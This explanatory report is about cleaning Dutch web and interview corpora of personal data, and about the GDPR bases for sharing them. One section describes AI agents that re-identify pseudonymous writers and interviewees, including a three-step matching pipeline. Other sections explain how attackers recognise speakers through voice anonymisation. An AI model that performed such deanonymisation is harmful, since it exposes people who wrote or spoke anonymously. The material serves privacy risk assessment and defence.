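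Researchers test tools for this broader task on the Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB), a set of English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators marked whatever could identify someone. Such annotation is hard even for people, because they cannot rely on a fixed list of categories. Much less annotated text is available in other languages. In *PGV-PII*, Szawerna and Suchardt annotated ten Swedish texts and their English counterparts, largely following TAB. Twenty texts are enough to try out the annotation scheme but far too few to measure a tool's recall. A holder of Dutch web pages will probably have to annotate its own test set.

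### Deleting, masking or replacing

Deleting an e-mail address may leave a broken sentence. Replacing it with a label such as "e-mail address" keeps the sentence readable and shows users that something is missing. Langlais and colleagues rejected both methods because changing the form of the text could make a model worse at handling real addresses and numbers. They replaced personal data with realistic invented values instead.

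Another advantage of invented values is that a reader cannot easily tell a real number the filter missed from the fakes around it. But the person who checks the corpus cannot tell either, unless the holder keeps a private record of every replacement. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person. The StarCoder team avoided the equivalent problem with IP addresses by choosing replacements from ranges that do not work on the public internet.

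Masking names removes more useful information than masking phone numbers. A model trained on a corpus with no names could not learn from it who wrote the Dutch constitution of 1848 or who is prime minister now. For the fact database Wikidata, one of GPT-NL's sources, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*) kept entries about people who have a Wikipedia page and excluded the rest. This rule preserves most historical facts, but it also keeps entries about people who became known against their will, such as crime victims. Living public figures are still data subjects, so the entries about them remain personal data.

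Deduplication comes after masking because masking can make similar pages identical. In C4, *What's In My Big Data?* found pages from a reverse phone lookup site, all made from one template and each with a different number. A program that looks for exact copies would keep all of them. Once the numbers are masked, many of the pages may become identical, and the program can remove all but one. HPLT's method also catches near-copies. Removing duplicates matters for training because, as Saha and Sinha report, models reproduce repeated passages far more often than unique ones. It makes less difference to someone who reads the corpus itself, since one copy remains.

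### How much is left

If 3% of the university's 10 million pages contain a telephone number or an e-mail address, and the filter finds it on 95% of those pages, then it cleans 285,000 of the 300,000 affected pages and misses 15,000. Both rates are illustrative. The result is worse with the rates that Langlais and colleagues measured, although those rates cover only phone numbers, in a different collection of texts.

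| Share of affected pages that the filter finds | Where the rate comes from | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Illustrative | 15,000 |
| 85% | Langlais and colleagues, custom patterns | 45,000 |
| 55–60% | Langlais and colleagues, Presidio's base settings | 120,000–135,000 |

The 3% may also be wrong. At Dolma's rates, the filter would mask or remove only about 2,100 of the 10 million pages. But Dolma's figures include only what its filter matched, which may not be all the personal data in the text, and its text may have differed from the university's. The university therefore has to measure its own rates.

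Checking a few pages after filtering can easily miss the personal data that remains. If 15,000 pages in a corpus of 10 million are still affected, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. It is better to draw the sample before filtering, mark the numbers and addresses by hand, and then see which ones the filter finds. If 3% of pages are affected, a sample of 10,000 would include about 300 of them. If the filter caught 285 of these, its true recall would probably lie between 92% and 97%, which would leave 9,000 to 24,000 affected pages in the full corpus. Reading 10,000 pages is a lot of work, but annotators could also mark names in the same sample to measure the name detector's recall. The EDPB separately recommends spot-checking random samples for factual accuracy.

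Thousands of such pages remain, so the university could not claim that the corpus is anonymous. For that, the likelihood of identification would have to be insignificant for everyone in it. Even a perfect filter for phone numbers and e-mail addresses would not make the corpus anonymous, because other pages contain names and life stories. The filter is still useful if the university makes no such claim. Strangers can no longer use the corpus to call or write to people on 285,000 pages, and the university no longer shares details that hardly anyone needs for training a model or studying Dutch. The EDPB lists filters of this kind among the measures for data minimisation.

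### Identifying people from the text that remains

Rogers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that longer passages of text are almost impossible to anonymise. Since then, language models have made it much cheaper to identify the people in such passages. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and a set of profiles and conversations that contained no real names. Some came from Hacker News, a technology forum, and others from interviews that the AI company Anthropic conducted using an automated interviewer. The agent identified people "at high precision", doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

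The same team also tried to match people between two databases without searching the web. A language model first extracts details that bear on identity from each person's text. The program then finds likely matches by converting these details into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions are similar. Finally, the model compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. This attack works on ordinary text from any platform, whereas older ones, such as the attack on film ratings released by Netflix, needed data organised in tables. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer assume that finding them would take too much effort.

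High precision means that the agent was usually right when it named somebody, but it does not measure how many people the agent could name. The agent has far less information about someone who has left a single comment under a recipe than about a regular forum user. However, even a few correct identifications would refute a claim that a corpus is anonymous.

Other experiments suggest the same. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also re-identified participants in the Anthropic interviews, about a month after the company had published them. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested web-searching agents on text that had already been anonymised. As a defence, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses language models to anonymise text against such agents. A defence that rewrites the text, however, changes the wording that linguists want to study. It would also do little to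 protect a web page whose original is still online if enough of the wording survived for a search engine to find it.

### Synthetic text as a substitute

The EDPB advises developers to consider synthetic data before they collect any personal data, and to replace real data with synthetic data afterwards where feasible. In a text corpus, synthetic data is text that a program has written. The GPT-NL team accepts such text only if it can trace the content to a lawful source, as with machine translations. It excludes text that a model produces from a prompt alone, because it may be impossible to tell where the facts came from.

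Quality is one problem with synthetic text. Van Oort and colleagues used a script to turn Wikidata entries into Dutch sentences and had a language model paraphrase them, but the result was still not as good as human writing. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used a public set of synthetic financial documents in which personal details such as "John Doe" recurred. After filtering, partly by quality score, 27,636 of the 50,346 training documents remained. The researchers also had to remove phrases typical of an AI assistant.

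Synthetic text can contain personal data. If a model paraphrases a midwife's post that mentions her allergy, the paraphrase will probably mention it too. A model that writes from a prompt may repeat names and addresses memorised from its own training data. The corpus holder therefore has to run the same filters and checks on synthetic pages as on real ones.

How useful synthetic texts are depends on the recipient. The US company could perhaps train partly on synthetic Dutch, although Oepen and colleagues think such training, including its legal risks, needs more study. The Canadian university would learn little from synthetic texts about how Dutch people write, because no Dutch person wrote them.

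### Cleaning the university's pages

Nobody can read all the university's pages, but a small team using software could sort the 40,000 sites in a few weeks. The team could delete phone directories, patient forums, sites aimed at children and sites whose operators had barred crawlers. Municipal document archives deserve a separate check because of cases like Voorschoten.

On the remaining pages, the university could mask e-mail addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers in both applicants' copies. Names are a harder choice. The Canadian linguists may not need them and could accept a copy with every detected name masked, including those of politicians. The US company would probably want public figures left in, so the university would need a rule like GPT-NL's and would have to accept its mistakes. With either copy, the university should supply the measured recall for each type of information,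 so that the recipient knows roughly how much personal data remains.

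## Reducing what voices and transcripts reveal about speakers

Tools that mask names on web pages also work on interview transcripts, but they leave the recording unchanged, and a recording can identify a speaker who never gives a name. The holder of a speech corpus therefore has to treat the audio and the transcript separately. How much treatment each needs depends partly on how the GDPR classifies a voice.

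### What a recording discloses

Software can estimate a speaker's sex, age, emotional state and ethnic background from a recording, and detect signs of some illnesses. In *The GDPR & Speech Data*, Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues (2019) trace the clues in speech to the body, which shapes the voice's timbre, and to upbringing, education and social background, which shape accent, rhythm and choice of words. They also cite research that claims to predict sexual orientation from speech.

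A sensitive microphone may record a bystander across the room as well as the speaker. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that background noise, such as announcements at a train station, can also reveal a location.

### When a voice is biometric data

A recording of an identifiable speaker is personal data. Whether it is also biometric data depends on how it is processed. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Merely storing an audio file involves no such processing, but using software to compute a voiceprint from it does. A voiceprint is a list of numbers that differs from speaker to speaker. Recital 51 makes the same distinction for photographs.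 Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when it is done "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person.

A bank that recognises callers by their voices processes special-category data because it uses biometric data to identify people uniquely, while a linguist who measures vowels does not, at least on this ground. Many transcription programs compute voiceprints to separate the interviewer's turns from the interviewee's, and it is debatable whether telling two people apart counts as unique identification.

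Some researchers describe the law more broadly. *VoxGuard* (2025), a study of attacks on disguised voices, states that the GDPR explicitly classifies voice as personal data and sometimes as biometric data, but the GDPR's definition of biometric data mentions only facial images and fingerprints as examples. Nautsch and colleagues consider speech likely to be sensitive data because it reflects biological and behavioural characteristics. That reasoning leaves out the requirement of technical processing, but their argument based on the other traits that speech reveals is stronger.

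### Traits that someone could infer

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice considered whether the other categories in Article 9, such as health and sexual orientation, include facts that a reader has to deduce. The head of a publicly funded Lithuanian body had refused to file a declaration of private interests, part of which an ethics commission would have published online. The form asked for the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could often work out the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data which indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

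An interview in which a man mentions his husband closely resembles the Lithuanian case, where anyone could infer a person's sexual orientation. Voice traits are harder to classify. A slight tremor suggests Parkinson's disease only to a neurologist or a program trained to detect it, and an accent is better evidence of where someone grew up than of their ethnic origin.

Under the EDPB's guidelines on video surveillance, which predate the ruling, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not special-category data in itself, but Article 9 applies if somebody processes the footage to deduce such information. By that reasoning, a university that stores a recording of a tremor would not be processing health data, but a company that used the recording to train a Parkinson's detector would be. The ruling makes this distinction less secure, because it applied Article 9 even though the Lithuanian commission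 was not trying to find out anyone's sexual orientation.

The Dutch university should assume that Article 9 applies to the interviews, whether or not the voices alone count as special-category data. Among 600 people talking about their lives, some will have mentioned an illness, a church or a political party. The EDPB notes, citing the Court's judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that a dataset with some special-category data must be treated as special-category data throughout if the parts cannot be processed separately.

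### What the transcript reveals on its own

Publishing only the transcripts removes the voice and most of what a listener could infer from it. Nobody can then compare the speaker's voice with a podcast, a voicemail message or a video on social media. Leaving out the audio does not affect a language model trained only on text.

This protection fails if the words identify the speaker, as the ferryman's story would even with every name masked. AI agents have already identified interviewees from text of this kind, as the previous section described.

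Masking also does little to protect the relatives and colleagues whom speakers talk about, because someone who recognises the speaker will usually know who "my mother" is. The holder has to find the passages about other people's health, crimes or relationships and decide whether the corpus needs them.

The style of transcription also affects how much a transcript reveals about the speaker. Linguists often spell dialect words as the speaker pronounced them and mark each pause and repetition. Such a transcript can show that someone stammers, even without the audio.

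Time stamps cause two further problems. Suppose a radio station once broadcast a clip from an interview and named the speaker. Anyone with the clip could match its pauses to a time-stamped transcript, then read the rest of what that person said. Time stamps for individual sounds also show how long the speaker holds each one. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, attackers have used these durations to recognise speakers whose voices had been disguised. The university can avoid both problems by numbering the turns in the conversation and keeping the time stamps to itself. The recipient can then still study grammar, but not speech rate.

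### How software disguises a voice

If a recipient needs audio, the holder can replace each speaker's voice with a different one. Speech researchers call this speaker anonymisation, although the result is often not anonymous in the legal sense.

The software first splits the recording into separate descriptions of its content, its pitch and rhythm, and the speaker's voiceprint. It then replaces the voiceprint with that of an invented "pseudo-speaker". One standard system takes the 200 voices in a pool that are least like the original, picks 100 of them at random and averages their voiceprints. Another generates an artificial voiceprint, checks that it is different enough from the real one, and multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Finally, a speech synthesiser combines the content, pitch and rhythm with the new voiceprint to make a new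 recording.

The separation is imperfect, so traces of the speaker remain in the content and rhythm. A more drastic method is to transcribe the recording automatically and have a synthetic voice read the text. This removes accent, hesitation, emotion and nearly everything else except the words.

### How well the disguise works

Researchers test these systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020. An attacker's program compares a disguised recording with recordings of a known person and gives each pair a similarity score. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as matches. Lowering the threshold misses fewer true matches but produces more false ones. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals the missed-match rate. An EER of 0% means the attacker always recognises the speaker, and 50% is no better than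 guessing.

The *word error rate* (WER) measures damage to the content. It is the number of words that a speech recogniser substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

How well anonymisation protects speakers depends heavily on the attacker. A "lazy-informed" attacker identifies speakers with a program trained on ordinary speech. A "semi-informed" attacker runs the anonymisation software on many other recordings and trains the program on the output. The holder of a public corpus should expect a semi-informed attacker, because anyone can download published anonymisation software.

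In the 2024 competition, 13 teams submitted 36 systems. Undisguised speech had an EER of 4.6% and a WER of 1.85%. Six systems reached an EER of at least 40% against a semi-informed attacker, though two of them broke the rules. The system with the highest EER, 49.5%, transcribed the speech and generated new speech from the transcript. Its WER was only 3.75%, but a program that recognised 71% of emotions in the original recordings recognised 30.6% in the new ones. Guessing among the four emotions would have scored 25%.

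Better attackers soon lowered these figures. In the contest described in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven of the systems. The best attacks cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the EERs of the best systems stayed above 25%. According to the conclusion of the later paper on the 2024 competition, the EERs of four leading systems fell below 20%, but this contradicts the paper's discussion and the contest results. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) found that published results for other systems, tested against weak attackers, also overstated the protection, in the worst case by 74%.

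For the 2026 competition, the organisers trained the attacker on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices before adapting it to each system. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 21.3% for a standard system that had scored 34% in 2024.

Test results for one system show how much a speaker's protection depends on the attacker. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that disguises a voice with a delay of half a second. Speech recognition on the disguised voice had a word error rate of about 4.3% in both tests. The equal error rate for recognizing the speaker, which is higher when the voice is better disguised, was 49% with one attacker and 18% with the other.

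| Attacker | EER in the 2024 test | EER in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary speech (lazy-informed) | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Trained on disguised speech (semi-informed) | 32.3% | 18.0% |

Kim and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly, because the attackers differ. However, the strongest attacker is the one that matters when deciding whether to release recordings.

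None of these figures is for Dutch. The closest language in the 2026 plan is German, and Miao and colleagues tested two similar systems on it. One kept a modified version of the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing, and its EER was 12.1%. The other generated all three from the text and reached 47.3%, which suggests that much of what identifies speakers is how they speak, not only how their voices sound. Both had a WER above 30%, compared with 5.9% for the original German recordings. A Dutch holder would have to run its own tests before relying on either approach.

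The main tests also used recordings that were easier to process than interviews. They came from audiobooks, in which one person reads clearly, whereas people in interviews interrupt each other and speak over background noise.

Average scores can hide poor protection for some speakers. One system in the 2024 competition had an EER of 34% for women but 20% for men. The EDPB's test must be met for every speaker, so a good average is not enough to make a corpus anonymous. Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, propose measuring linkability and singling out instead, two criteria from the 2014 opinion that the EDPB has since revised. Tomashenko and colleagues report that these measures show more remaining risk than the EER.

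Disguising a speaker's identity does not necessarily disguise other traits. *VoxGuard* reports that simple attacks recovered sex and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues built a system that also alters rhythm, speaking style and accent, and found that it protected better against attacks that use these cues. Using such a system on a dialect corpus would remove the features linguists want to study.

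A mathematical guarantee would be more reassuring than evidence that a system resists the attacks known so far. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) offers such a guarantee, and its test results are competitive with those of many of the 2024 systems. But a guarantee about the voice cannot protect a speaker whose words identify him, for example when he describes his own ferry.

### Finding one speaker among 600

*Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* criticises the equal error rate because it describes a comparison between two voices, while someone with a copy of a corpus can search all of it.

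Suppose a man has a voicemail from a neighbour and wants to find her interview among the university's 600. His program has an EER of 10%, so it has a 90% chance of including her in its list of matches, but it also wrongly matches about 10% of the other 599 speakers, or 60 people. He ends up with a list of about 61 names or codes and cannot tell which is hers.

That list alone does not identify her. But if the corpus has 50 speakers from each of the 12 Dutch provinces and he knows that she grew up in Zeeland, he can rule out everyone from the other provinces. The program wrongly matches only about five of the 49 other speakers from Zeeland. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

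| EER | Example | Chance that the right speaker is on the list | False matches among 599 others | False matches among 49 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Roughly, undisguised speech | 95% | 30 | 2–3 |
| 10% | Illustrative | 90% | 60 | 5 |
| 18% | LiveAnon, 2026 attacker | 82% | 108 | 9 |
| 32% | LiveAnon, 2024 attacker | 68% | 192 | 16 |
| 50% | Guessing | 50% | 300 | 24–25 |

The topic of an interview can narrow the list much further. If the neighbour used to run a ferry and only three speakers mention doing so, the program has a 73% chance of matching her and neither of the others (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even without the program, someone could probably identify her by reading the three transcripts.

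These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is too simple. People of the same sex and region tend to sound alike, so the false matches will probably include more women from Zeeland than the table implies. But the tests compare single utterances. An attacker who knows that hundreds of utterances come from one interviewee can combine their scores, which should make recognition easier. Kim and colleagues say they have not explored linkability across utterances.

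The EDPB warns that even when a person matches several records, someone may still be able to infer information about them if most of those records share a value. If nearly all 61 speakers on the list belonged to the same church, the man would learn his neighbour's probable religion without finding her interview.

### Bleeping, cutting and sharing measurements

Software bleeps a name by using the time stamps to find where the speaker says it and replacing that stretch with a tone. *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* (2022) describes this as a common technique. If the recogniser mistranscribes an unusual surname, the search will miss it, and if the alignment is slightly off, the first syllable may remain audible. The holder also has to mask the name in the transcript.

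Bleeping out names leaves the speaker's voice and the rest of their story intact. It also removes examples of names, which are among the words a speech recogniser most needs in its training data, and interrupts the intonation that some researchers study. A model trained to generate speech might learn to produce the bleeps, so the holder should mark where they occur.

Cutting whole passages protects relatives better, because it removes the story along with the names. If the university cut an average of three minutes from each interview, it would lose 30 of its 400 hours. The cuts would remove a disproportionate amount of relaxed speech, which sociolinguists especially value, because people tend to speak most freely about family, illness and conflict. Somebody would also have to read every transcript to choose the passages.

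A holder can also share acoustic measurements instead of audio. A table of average vowel measurements for each province may well be anonymous if enough speakers contributed. Detailed measurements for every fraction of a second are less likely to be anonymous, because the attacker's program in the 2024 competition took such measurements as its input, and a synthesiser can often turn them back into intelligible speech.

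Features designed to capture only the content of speech may also identify the speaker. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a speech recogniser to identify which of 40 people was talking. It was right 28.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Sharing features instead of audio also limits research to questions that can be answered with the chosen features, and researchers can't check a surprising result against the audio.

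### Preparing the university's interviews

The US company wants text for its models and the Canadian linguists study syntax, so neither needs the recordings. The university could give each of them a transcript without time stamps, with names and places masked and the most sensitive passages about relatives removed. It should also replace exact ages and birthplaces with broad age groups and provinces. These copies would still be personal data because of the life stories in them.

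If the Canadians later wanted to study pronunciation, disguised voices would be of little use, because the software might alter the sounds they wanted to measure. They would need the original recordings, which the university could protect only by controlling who hears them and where.

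## Finding a legal basis for passing on scraped web text

After filtering, the Dutch university still holds millions of pages about identifiable people. Before it gives anyone a copy, it needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Three do not apply, because the university has no contract with the people on the pages, no law obliges it to share web text, and sharing the text is not necessary to protect anyone's life. Consent, the public task and legitimate interests remain. For special-category data, the university also needs an exception under Article 9, which is harder to find.

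### Why consent is seldom available

Only the person the data are about can consent. The EDPB thinks consent will most probably not work for scraping, because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all. A forum's owner can license its text, which settles a copyright question, but cannot consent for the members who wrote the posts, let alone for the people they wrote about. People can also withdraw consent, as beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, but a holder cannot easily undo a release.

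Consent is realistic for a small corpus, such as the posts of 30 bloggers who have each signed a form. Sometimes it is the only option. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations with their coaches. The clients expect confidentiality, so the platform needs their consent.

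### Public task or legitimate interests

A private holder, such as a company or foundation, will normally rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) warn against treating this basis as either a last resort or an automatic choice. Article 6 bars public authorities from using it "in the performance of their tasks". The CNIL lets a public body rely on it only for activities, such as managing staff, that are not strictly necessary for its specific tasks.

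A public body performing its own tasks relies on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest. EU or national law has to lay down the task, but it need not describe every operation. The Dutch Higher Education and Research Act gives universities the tasks of teaching, doing research and transferring knowledge to society. Giving research material to other researchers fits that description well, so Article 6(1)(e) can probably serve as the legal basis for sending the Canadian university its copy, provided that the linguists need the data they receive.

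The US company's request fits the university's task less well. Supplying raw text for a commercial product is far from research and hard to call necessary for that task, even though universities pass knowledge on to industry and a working Dutch language model has some public value. If supplying the text falls outside the task, the ban on using legitimate interests doesn't apply, and the university would have to pass the same test as a private holder. The university should decide which basis applies before it releases anything and record its reasons.

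The company could not use EU rules on the reuse of public-sector data as the missing legal basis. According to the EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a press release on their joint opinion, the current framework for access granted by public bodies neither requires those bodies to allow reuse nor provides a legal basis for it.

The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines contain the most detailed guidance on legitimate interests for web text. They do not cover public bodies or organisations that only supply datasets, so the university and a foundation that publishes its own crawl both have to rely on advice written for developers who keep the text for their own models.

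### Stating the interest and showing the need

A holder must pass all three steps of the legitimate-interests test. The holder needs a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepted in its earlier opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), that developing a conversational assistant, detecting fraud and improving the detection of threats to a computer system could all qualify. If nobody yet knows what a general-purpose model will be used for, the EDPB recommends stating the objective of developing it, including whether that objective is commercial or scientific. The CNIL's examples of legitimate interests include scientific research and helping the public to find information.

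Making money can also be a legitimate interest, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024). The Dutch tennis association had sold members' details to a sports retailer and a lottery company, and the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. Organisations that crawl the web can seldom ask the people whose data they collect, but under the Court's reasoning they must still look for a less intrusive way to reach their goal.

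Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties. The university could therefore rely on the US company's interest in building a better Dutch assistant. A holder that publishes its corpus openly cannot name the third parties, so it has to cite a broader interest, such as "supporting the development of Dutch language models". The CNIL gives such broad interests less weight, and cites "providing new services to its users" as an example of one that is too broad.

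Processing is necessary only if it serves the purpose and no equally effective method would be less intrusive. For training, the EDPB suggests narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic text. For sharing, the holder must also justify the form of release. If other laboratories want to repeat an experiment, it is enough to give copies to those that apply. An open download would expose the same people's data to everyone else without helping the experiment.

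A holder might reply that its purpose is to let anyone use the corpus without asking. An open download is then necessary by definition, so the second step excludes nothing. A regulator would probably accept the purpose for the sake of argument and weigh the value of that freedom at the third step. Open access does have some value. The CNIL says that open-source models can benefit research and education, and make it easier to review a model and reduce its bias, provided there are sufficient safeguards. Much the same applies to corpora, since outsiders cannot look for errors or leaked addresses in text they cannot read.

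### Weighing a release against the people in the text

In the third step, the EDPB first considers people's interest in controlling what happens to their data, and the risk that they will write less freely if they feel that someone is collecting everything they post. The EDPB also worries that a model connected to a search tool could identify people who wanted to write anonymously. A published corpus makes this possible without a model, because anyone can search the text.

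The kind and amount of data matter as well. The EDPB gives sensitive information more weight, and besides special-category data it mentions location data, financial data and anything about minors. It also treats large, indiscriminate collections as more intrusive than small ones, which counts against the university's corpus of 40,000 sites.

Publishing is also harder to reverse than training. The EDPB is concerned that developers cannot easily delete someone's data from a trained model. A publisher cannot recall the copies it has given away or the models that others train on them. The CNIL lists the difficulty of passing on people's requests as a specific risk of shared and open-source datasets.

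Much of the argument will depend on what people could reasonably expect. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. In its two clear-cut examples, users of a content-sharing platform can expect developers to take what they upload if the platform allows scraping and tells them so, but not if it blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training. The CNIL is firmer about the second case and considers processing to be outside people's expectations if the holder did not exclude sites that object in this way.

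Most of the 40,000 sites probably fall between these examples. They allow search engines to crawl them and have never told their visitors anything about AI. Someone who asked for advice about a divorce on such a site in 2009 could foresee that a search engine would list the question, but could hardly foresee that a university would later give it to a foreign company. The EDPB accepts that people now know more about scraping, but does not accept that they expect it from every organisation and for every purpose. It is also wary of online directories in which anyone can look up one person's address, because people who know about the directory may not realise that a program can copy all of it.

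An open release makes these expectations harder to assess, because the holder does not know what users will do. The CNIL gives the example of data used to build an open-source image classifier that someone else then uses to sort people by sexual orientation, which nobody in the data could have expected. A holder that shares the data with one named company at least knows which uses to assess.

If the balancing test goes against the holder, the holder can add safeguards and repeat the test. The EDPB suggests leaving out content that could endanger particular groups, setting a time limit on what to collect, publishing an updated list of scraped sites, and letting people object before collection. The university has already crawled the pages, but it could publish the list of sites and accept objections for a few months before it releases anything.

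Safeguards that the GDPR already requires should not count as extra ones. The phone-number filter therefore helps less than one might hope, because data minimisation already calls for it. However, the EDPB does not fully separate the two groups. It lists leaving out intrusive sites both in its advice on minimisation and among the measures that can improve the balance.

### Two worked examples from the EDPB

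In Example 6 of the draft guidelines, an organisation collects publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice-generating tool. It does nothing further to protect the recordings or prevent malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests.

In Example 7, an organisation builds a text generator from freely accessible sources whose content the data subjects have "manifestly made" public. It leaves out text whose copyright holders object, takes measures against memorisation and regurgitation, restricts problematic output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The EDPB says the balancing test may generally be considered met in such a case.

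The university would like its corpus to resemble the second example, but hardly any general crawl would meet the condition about sources. A crawl can include a local news report about a car accident or a forum post about somebody's boss, with data that the injured driver or the boss did not publish. The safeguards also concern a model and its output, which a publisher cannot control once it has delivered the text.

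Example 6 applies more easily to web text. An open release of the university's pages without conditions would lack protection for the data and limits on misuse, the two things the EDPB found missing in that example. Text cannot be used to imitate someone's voice, so the risk is different, but a publisher that takes neither measure would have trouble explaining why its case should be decided differently.

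### Data collected for another purpose

A holder that collected pages for one purpose and wants to share them for another also has to check that the purposes are compatible. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider: the link between the purposes, the context of the collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation. The holder can skip this assessment if those people consent or a suitable law permits the new use.

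If the university crawled the pages to study Dutch, the Canadians' work on syntax has the same purpose. Even if the purposes differed, Article 5 treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the research safeguards are in place. The amendments in the Digital Omnibus would make this clearer. According to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), they mean that researchers who apply such safeguards may no longer need an Article 6(4) assessment.

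The US company's purpose has little in common with linguistics beyond using the same text. The people on the pages have no relationship with the university, some pages contain sensitive information, and the text would end up in a product with many users. The university could limit the harm by contract, but it would still struggle to argue that the purposes are compatible. Recital 50 suggests that a compatible reuse needs no separate legal basis, but this is little help here because the company's use is the least likely to be compatible.

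A holder planning a new crawl can avoid much of this by deciding in advance that it will supply developers and announcing that purpose. It would still need a legal basis for supplying them, and a stated purpose of "any future use" would not be specific enough.

News archives raise the same problem, even though their contents were public from the start. A newspaper names people to inform its readers, under special rules for journalism. A model developer that licenses the archive mostly wants well-written language and facts. The people in the archive include defendants, patients and victims, few of whom chose to appear in it. A model might mention an old arrest to a user who would never have searched the archive for it. The publisher could improve its legal position by removing court reports and older stories about private individuals, though this would make the archive somewhat less valuable.

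The Italian data-protection authority considered such a deal in November 2024, after GEDI, which publishes *La Repubblica*, had agreed to supply content to OpenAI. The authority warned that handing over the archive could breach the GDPR, because GEDI's impact assessment had not adequately analysed the legal basis for passing on the archive's personal data. It also doubted that GEDI could guarantee people's right to object. The warning covered planned processing and involved no fine, but it concerned the supplier, whose position the EDPB's draft largely leaves aside.

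### Special-category data in scraped pages

The Article 9 exception for data that someone has manifestly made public looks like the most promising one for web text. The Court of Justice read it narrowly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, requiring that internet users have clearly chosen, for example through their settings, to make the information accessible to an unlimited number of people.

The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A politician's own campaign site meets this condition, and so does a signed blog about living with multiple sclerosis. A corpus of such sites could rely on the exception for what the writers reveal about themselves. To apply it to a general crawl, software would have to identify who wrote each sensitive sentence and whom it describes. It cannot do this reliably when a forum user quotes another member or writes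 about her son.

The EDPB therefore looks to a judgment about search engines. In *GC and Others* (case C-136/17, 2019), four people wanted Google to remove links to pages about them, on matters such as political activity, Scientology and a criminal conviction. Any index of the web contains some special-category data, though Google had never chosen to collect it. If Article 9 applied in full to Google from the moment of indexing, running a search engine would hardly be possible.

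The Court refused to exempt search engines, but held that the prohibition applies to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to assess a link when someone asks it to remove that link from the results for their name.

The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training, but stresses that it is no general exemption. It sets four conditions:

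- The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- It involves special-category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
- The controller finds it difficult or impossible to tell whether such data are present, and so to avoid collecting them.
- The controller takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the dissemination of such data.

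The publisher of a corpus resembles a search engine in that its software collects pages regardless of whom they are about. But the publisher distributes copies of those pages, which weakens the comparison, because a search result only links to a page that its author can still change or delete.

Whether the sensitive data are residual depends on how well the publisher has cleaned the corpus. If the university left a patient forum in, it could not call the diagnoses there accidental. The university would meet the third condition more easily because nobody can read 10 million pages, but that argument weakens as software gets better at recognising health information.

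The fourth condition is the main obstacle, because a publisher can meet only some of the minimum expectations that the EDPB lists for controllers.

| What the EDPB expects at least | Can the publisher of a corpus do it? |
|---|---|
| Filter the crawl and exclude sites that by their nature hold sensitive data | Yes |
| Delete special-category data once identified, including after a plausible request | In its own copy; in copies already sent out, only with the recipients' help |
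| Prevent extraction from the model and test it against privacy attacks | No, unless it also develops the model |
| Monitor the finished system's output and block special-category data | No, unless it also runs the system |

One can read the condition in the publisher's favour, because it requires only what is within a controller's powers, and a publisher has no power over somebody else's model. On this reading, a publisher meets the condition if it filters carefully and deletes what people report.

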